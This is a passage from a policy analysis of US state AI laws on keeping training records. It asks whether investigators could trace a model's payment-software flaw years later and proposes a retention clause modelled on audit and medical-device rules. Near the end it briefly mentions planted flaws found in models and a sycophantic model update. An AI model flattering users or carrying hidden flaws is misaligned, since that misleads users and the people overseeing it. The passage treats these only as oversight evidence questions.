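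The result differs for the frontier AI framework because the developer publishes it repeatedly. Suppose the developer issues a new version every January and always redacts the test score that would block a release. In March 2033 it must still hold the redacted scores from January 2029 onward, but it may have destroyed those from 2027 and 2028. If it did, and it had changed the score in 2029, investigators would find the new score but not the one it applied to this model.

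The New York text signed in December 2025 would have preserved more. The developer would have kept its whole safety and security protocol, every dated revision and its test records until 30 June 2035. Investigators could therefore have read the threshold in force in July 2027. But the text from the New York State Senate defined the required tests around critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A developer could have passed every test without checking whether the model wrote secure payment software. Investigators could then have learned from its records that nobody had looked for the weakness, but not where it came from.

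Illinois audit reports would also still exist in March 2033. The audit duty begins in January 2028, more than seven months after training ended, so even the first auditor would see only what the developer had chosen to keep. The developer must retain each report for as long as a frontier model is "deployed" plus five years, which here means until at least 30 June 2035. Skadden paraphrases the period as the "life of the model" plus five years, which could end later if the developer kept using the model in-house until 2032. The earlier date is the better reading because in-house use does not count as deployment under the Act.

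California's rules on auditors and training data would give investigators little more to rely on. It is uncertain whether the ten-year rule for registered auditors would cover an Illinois audit signed in November 2029. If it did, the auditor would have to keep its supporting documents until November 2039. The developer may have removed its AB 2013 training-data summary from its website, leaving only a copy in a web archive.

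The vetoed SB 1047 would have required the developer to keep concerns raised through its internal reporting process, including any raised during training. If an engineer had raised one in April 2027, the developer would have had to keep the concern and the response until April 2034.

The table shows how far the surviving records would support each level of reconstruction. It assumes that the five-year redaction period runs from publication.

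| Law | What must still exist in March 2033 | Decisions taken | Data and stages used | Re-run of one stretch | Re-run of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Redacted framework passages from January 2029 onward | Slightly | No | No | No |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | The same | Slightly | No | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus audit reports from 2028 onward | Partly | Only what an auditor happened to describe | No | No |
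| California, AB 1405, if it applies | Evidence behind audits from 2029 onward | Partly | Only if an auditor relied on training logs | No | No |
| California, AB 2013 | Nothing | No | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as signed in 2025 (replaced) | Safety protocol with revisions, test records | Largely, for the decision to release | No | No | No |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Protocol, test records, audit reports, staff concerns; customer records if the developer rented its computing | Largely | Approximate dates of the run, if rented | No | No |

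The last two levels are out of reach because none of these laws makes a developer keep checkpoints or a data log.

### What a subpoena or a litigation hold could add

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony. An Attorney General who opened an investigation in March 2033 could use one to obtain material that the AI laws don't cover, such as code history, staff emails and the final weights, if the developer still had them. A cloud provider's invoices could also show when the training took place and roughly how much computing it used, and a contractor that wrote examples of payment software might have kept copies.

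But if the developer deleted its mid-training checkpoints in the summer of 2027, a subpoena issued more than five years later cannot recover them.

A litigation hold is a company's instruction to its staff to stop deleting relevant material once a lawsuit is foreseeable. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if the company then fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic files and loses some that cannot be replaced. The court may tell a jury to presume that the lost files were unfavorable to the company only if it finds that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. New York's state courts can also sanction negligent destruction, but only if the duty to preserve already existed. In the example, nobody expected a lawsuit over payment software in 2027, so the developer would face no sanction for clearing its disks.

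Criminal law has the same gap. The federal statute 18 U.S.C. § 1519 sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun, but it does not cover routine deletion to save storage.

An unrelated lawsuit can preserve evidence. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A similar order about training data in 2027 might have preserved a data log for investigators in 2033, if the company still had it after the case ended.

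Congress may soon issue more demands of this kind. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises by incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies. A subpoena early in 2027 could secure whatever remains of the training records that METR's investigators did not receive after the Hugging Face attack, but it would do little for a model whose fault nobody had noticed.

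### What a training-record clause would have to name

A retention duty would help in the example only if it applied before anyone suspected a problem and specified which records to keep, how often to save checkpoints, when the duty starts, who holds the files and who may see them.

The list of records matters because a duty to keep "training records" would let each developer decide what counts as one. The most useful files are mostly small: the data log with its hashes, configurations, code versions, fine-tuning examples, reward definitions and a dated note of every change to the run. A sample of scored reinforcement learning attempts would show what the rewards encouraged in practice. In the example, investigators could search the fine-tuning examples for the payment weakness and then check whether the scoring program had given higher scores to code that contained it.

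The list should also cover the earlier models used to make this one. If an older model wrote the faulty payment examples, the newer model's records alone would not explain why. New York's December 2025 text counted a model as a frontier model if its developer trained it on a frontier model's outputs and spent more than $5 million on computing. The current definitions have no such rule.

AI systems now do some of the work of changing a training run, so the notes would have to identify them as well as staff. In late October 2026, Senator Gounardes and Assembly Member Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would require quarterly reports on how much of a developer's AI research is automated. Press accounts mention no duty to keep training files. New York's legislative term ends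 in December, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

The interval between checkpoints determines how precisely investigators can date a change in behavior. Suppose the developer keeps 100 copies of the weights, evenly spaced by the computing used. If the payment weakness persists once it appears, investigators can test copy 50, then copy 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. After about seven tests, they know when it appeared to within 1 percent of the run. With ten copies, they would need four tests but could narrow it only to a tenth of the run, which might include several changes to the data or rewards.

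Evenly spaced copies could miss a short stage such as fine-tuning, which may use less than 1 percent of the computing and fall entirely between two copies. The clause should also require a copy at the start and end of each stage and whenever an engineer changes a reward definition. For re-runs, the developer would need to keep some full checkpoints in pairs, at points that an outsider chooses at random.

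The duty to keep records has to start on the first day of training, since a rule that began on release would apply only after the developer had deleted most of its checkpoints. Even then, if a model crosses the 10^26 threshold during later reinforcement learning, its developer might have discarded the pretraining records before the law applied. Starting the duty at a tenth of the threshold would prevent this but would cover more companies. The duty could end five years after the model is withdrawn, as in the earlier bills, with a fixed maximum for models whose weights are public.

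The developer is the natural custodian of the weights, because storing them anywhere else creates another place to steal them from. But it should not hold the only evidence that its files are genuine, so it could deposit a hash of each record with a state office when it creates the record. A senior officer could also certify each year that the files still exist. The RAISE Act 2.0 already uses this kind of certification for other filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The clause would also need to name who takes over the duty after a sale or bankruptcy.

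States could base an access rule on the federal FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. These verifiers could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That right is of little use if the developer has already deleted the records, and retention without access would be nearly as weak. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the state should provide independent oversight, citing the short and restricted review of the Hugging Face attack. A state clause could let licensed examiners read the files on the developer's premises, under the copying limits that Illinois already allows, and give the Attorney General access after an incident.

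The clause would also need its own penalty, because the existing lists omit retention failures. PYMNTS reports that fines under the RAISE Act 2.0 could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. Such fines would far exceed what a developer could save by deleting its archive.

### Rules for auditors and medical device makers

Two established US rules settle most of the same questions. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen destroyed documents from its audits of Enron. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 2-06 requires auditors of public companies to keep working papers for seven years after finishing an audit. The rule covers documents that support the auditor's conclusions and, on significant matters, documents that contradict them. A training-record clause could similarly require developers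 to keep test results and staff comments that weighed against a release.

The auditing standards also require enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work and its results from the file. This describes the reader more precisely than "third parties," the term in New York's repealed test-record duty.

Medical device makers must keep production records under Part 820 of the Food and Drug Administration's rules. Older accounts call these the "device history record", but since 2 February 2026 Part 820 has relied mainly on an international standard, ISO 13485, which does not use that term. For each device or batch, the manufacturer must keep a record that makes it traceable and shows how many units the manufacturer made and approved for distribution. It must keep these records for at least the device's lifetime, and for no less than two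 years after release. The manufacturer defines that lifetime, so a similar rule for AI would let a developer shorten the time it must keep its own records.

| | Public-company auditors | Medical device makers | Possible training-record clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Working papers, including contrary evidence | Production record for each device or batch | Data log, configurations, code, rewards, change notes, checkpoints |
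| Start of the duty | End of the audit | Production, with a minimum counted from release | First day of training |
| Period | Seven years | Device's lifetime, at least two years | Deployment plus five years, with a maximum |
| Custodian | Audit firm | Manufacturer | Developer, with hashes deposited elsewhere |
| Outside access | Federal regulators and inspectors | FDA inspectors | Licensed examiners; Attorney General after an incident |

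Both rules are good precedents for the data log, the configurations and the change notes, which are ordinary documents. They are weaker precedents for checkpoints, because a device maker keeps a record of how it made a batch but does not have to preserve the half-finished product at 100 points on the production line.

### The case for such a clause

*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an article in the trade publication *Accounting Today*, argues that oversight of AI "begins too late" without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The example supports the point about records, because by 2033 the investigators would have no training data to examine, whichever experts they hired.

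Snyder's argument for licensed examiners also supports the clause. He told StateScoop that regulators and the public mostly depend on what companies volunteer or what employees disclose, sometimes losing their careers as a result. If the law required companies to keep certain files, employees would not have to copy them and investigators would know what to ask for. New York's legislature has endorsed the general aim. Its findings in the amended RAISE Act, printed by the New York State Senate, refer to building "a robust and transparent evidence environment", though the Act itself relies on disclosure.

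### The objections and the replies

The enormous files from a frontier training run would be affordable to store, even with staff time and backups. At the sizes and price assumed earlier, 100 copies of the weights at 2 terabytes each and 40 full checkpoints at 10 terabytes each would fill 600 terabytes, and a data log of 15 trillion tokens would add about 60. Storing all of this from January 2027 to June 2035 would cost about $670,000 before staff time and backups, or less than 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. The cost would be prohibitive only if the clause also required exactly reproducible training.

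Keeping the data may also conflict with duties to delete it. As part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, Anthropic agreed to destroy books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. California's privacy law lets people ask a company to delete their personal information, although it exempts information that the company needs to meet a legal obligation. A clause could let developers replace such files with hashes and a description. An investigator could still confirm that a known book was in the data, but could not read a file that nobody else had kept.

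Developers can also argue that these files contain their most valuable trade secrets. The order of the data and the design of the rewards may be worth more to a competitor than anything in a published framework. But the clause would not make the files public, and examiners could read them under the Illinois limits on copying. The risk of a leak increases if the files become evidence in a lawsuit. Courts routinely limit who may see trade secrets, but they cannot prevent every leak.

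Security is a harder problem because a thief could steal any of the 140 archived checkpoints, and those from before safety training might answer dangerous requests that the released model refuses. The developer can encrypt the archive and keep it offline, which makes it safer than the live copy serving customers. But after the withdrawal in June 2030, the archive might hold the only remaining copies, and the clause would prolong a risk that deletion would have ended. One compromise is to require the documents for the full period but let the developer delete most checkpoints two years after training. The investigators in the example would then still have the payment examples and reward definitions in 2033, but they could no longer test when the weakness appeared.

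Legal exposure gives companies another reason to resist retention duties. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's post on a federal AI bill, describes internal testing records and employee communications as part of a "new trove of potential evidence for prosecutors." The post does not oppose retention, but a company's lawyers could easily conclude that the company should keep fewer records. Staff might also write blander notes if they expected a prosecutor to read them. A clause could limit this by requiring specific entries, such as the date of each change, the person who approved it and the latest test results.

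Records can also protect a developer. Section 1427 of the amended RAISE Act preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused a harm. If a customer had added the payment weakness by fine-tuning the model on its own code, the developer's clean data log would be strong evidence that the developer was not at fault.

The records might also explain little. Auditors have found planted flaws by questioning a finished model, and OpenAI could give only a tentative cause for its sycophantic update despite having its own records. This is a fair argument against keeping checkpoints for many years, because few published investigations have depended on them. It is a weaker argument against keeping training examples and rewards, where OpenAI found the source of its models' creature words. In the payment case, investigators who had the fine-tuning examples could train a smaller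 model with and without the suspect ones and see whether the weakness appeared. The records that current laws require the developer to keep would not let them do this.
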